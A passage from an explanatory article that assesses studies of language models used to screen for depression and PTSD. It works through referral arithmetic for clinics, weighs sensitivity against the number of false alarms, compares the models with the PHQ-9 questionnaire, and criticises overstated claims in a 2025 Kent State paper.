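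Published studies often give too little information to judge these points. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered reported no confidence intervals. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* assessed 37 evaluations from 34 studies against five signs of readiness for clinical use, and none met all five. The most common problems included too little testing on outside data and reliance on laboratory recordings.

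### Referral decisions

Whether a screener is accurate enough depends on what a clinic does with the people the screener doesn't flag. Suppose a clinic has 555 patients like the Kent State participants and time for only 40 full interviews. It would find about six people with depression if it chose patients at random, and 23 if it interviewed the 40 whom GPT-4.1 Mini flagged. The model would be useful for deciding whom to see first. But if the clinic told the other 515 that they didn't have depression, it would be wrong about 58 of them.

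A clinic that wants to miss very few people needs a model with high sensitivity. The 2025 paper suggests that such models may serve as early-warning tools even if they produce more false alarms. This is reasonable up to a point, but the version of LLaMA 3 that found 98% of PTSD cases flagged nearly everyone. Using it would save few interviews, and interviewing everyone would also find the 2% it missed. A score with an adjustable cut-off would suit such a clinic better than a yes-or-no result.

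The clinic's choice of model can also affect which patients it interviews. Suppose two models each flag 60 of the same 200 patients but disagree about 36 of them. Each referral list would then include 18 patients who are missing from the other.

Most clinics already have a cheap alternative, the PHQ-9 questionnaire. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a 2026 review, concluded that language-based models perform about as well as standard questionnaires at screening for depression, though mostly in high-income countries. A model that only equals the PHQ-9 could still help if it works on conversations that patients have anyway, or finds people the questionnaire misses. To show that it finds those people, researchers would have to assess the same group with the model, the questionnaire and the diagnostic interview.

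### Product claims

The 2025 Kent State paper claims that models like these can offer "substantial improvements over traditional self-report screening tools". Its results don't support this, because none of its tables includes a questionnaire. Its title also includes the phrase "early diagnosis", but the SCID and the other interview took place in the same period. To show early detection, a study would have to follow people who don't yet have the disorder and find that the model flagged those who later developed it.

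The evidence would support a narrower claim for GPT-4.1 Mini. Among adults who had been through stressful experiences, more than half of the people it flagged for depression met the SCID criteria, but it missed about seven in ten of the people who met them. A company making such a claim should name the interview and the population, and give sensitivity and specificity from the same model at the same cut-off.

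It should also identify the exact system it tested, including the model version, the prompt and how the software divides long transcripts. LLaMA 3's accuracy for depression in the two Kent State papers ranged from 16% to 80%, so a company that changes any of these needs to test the new version against the interviews again.
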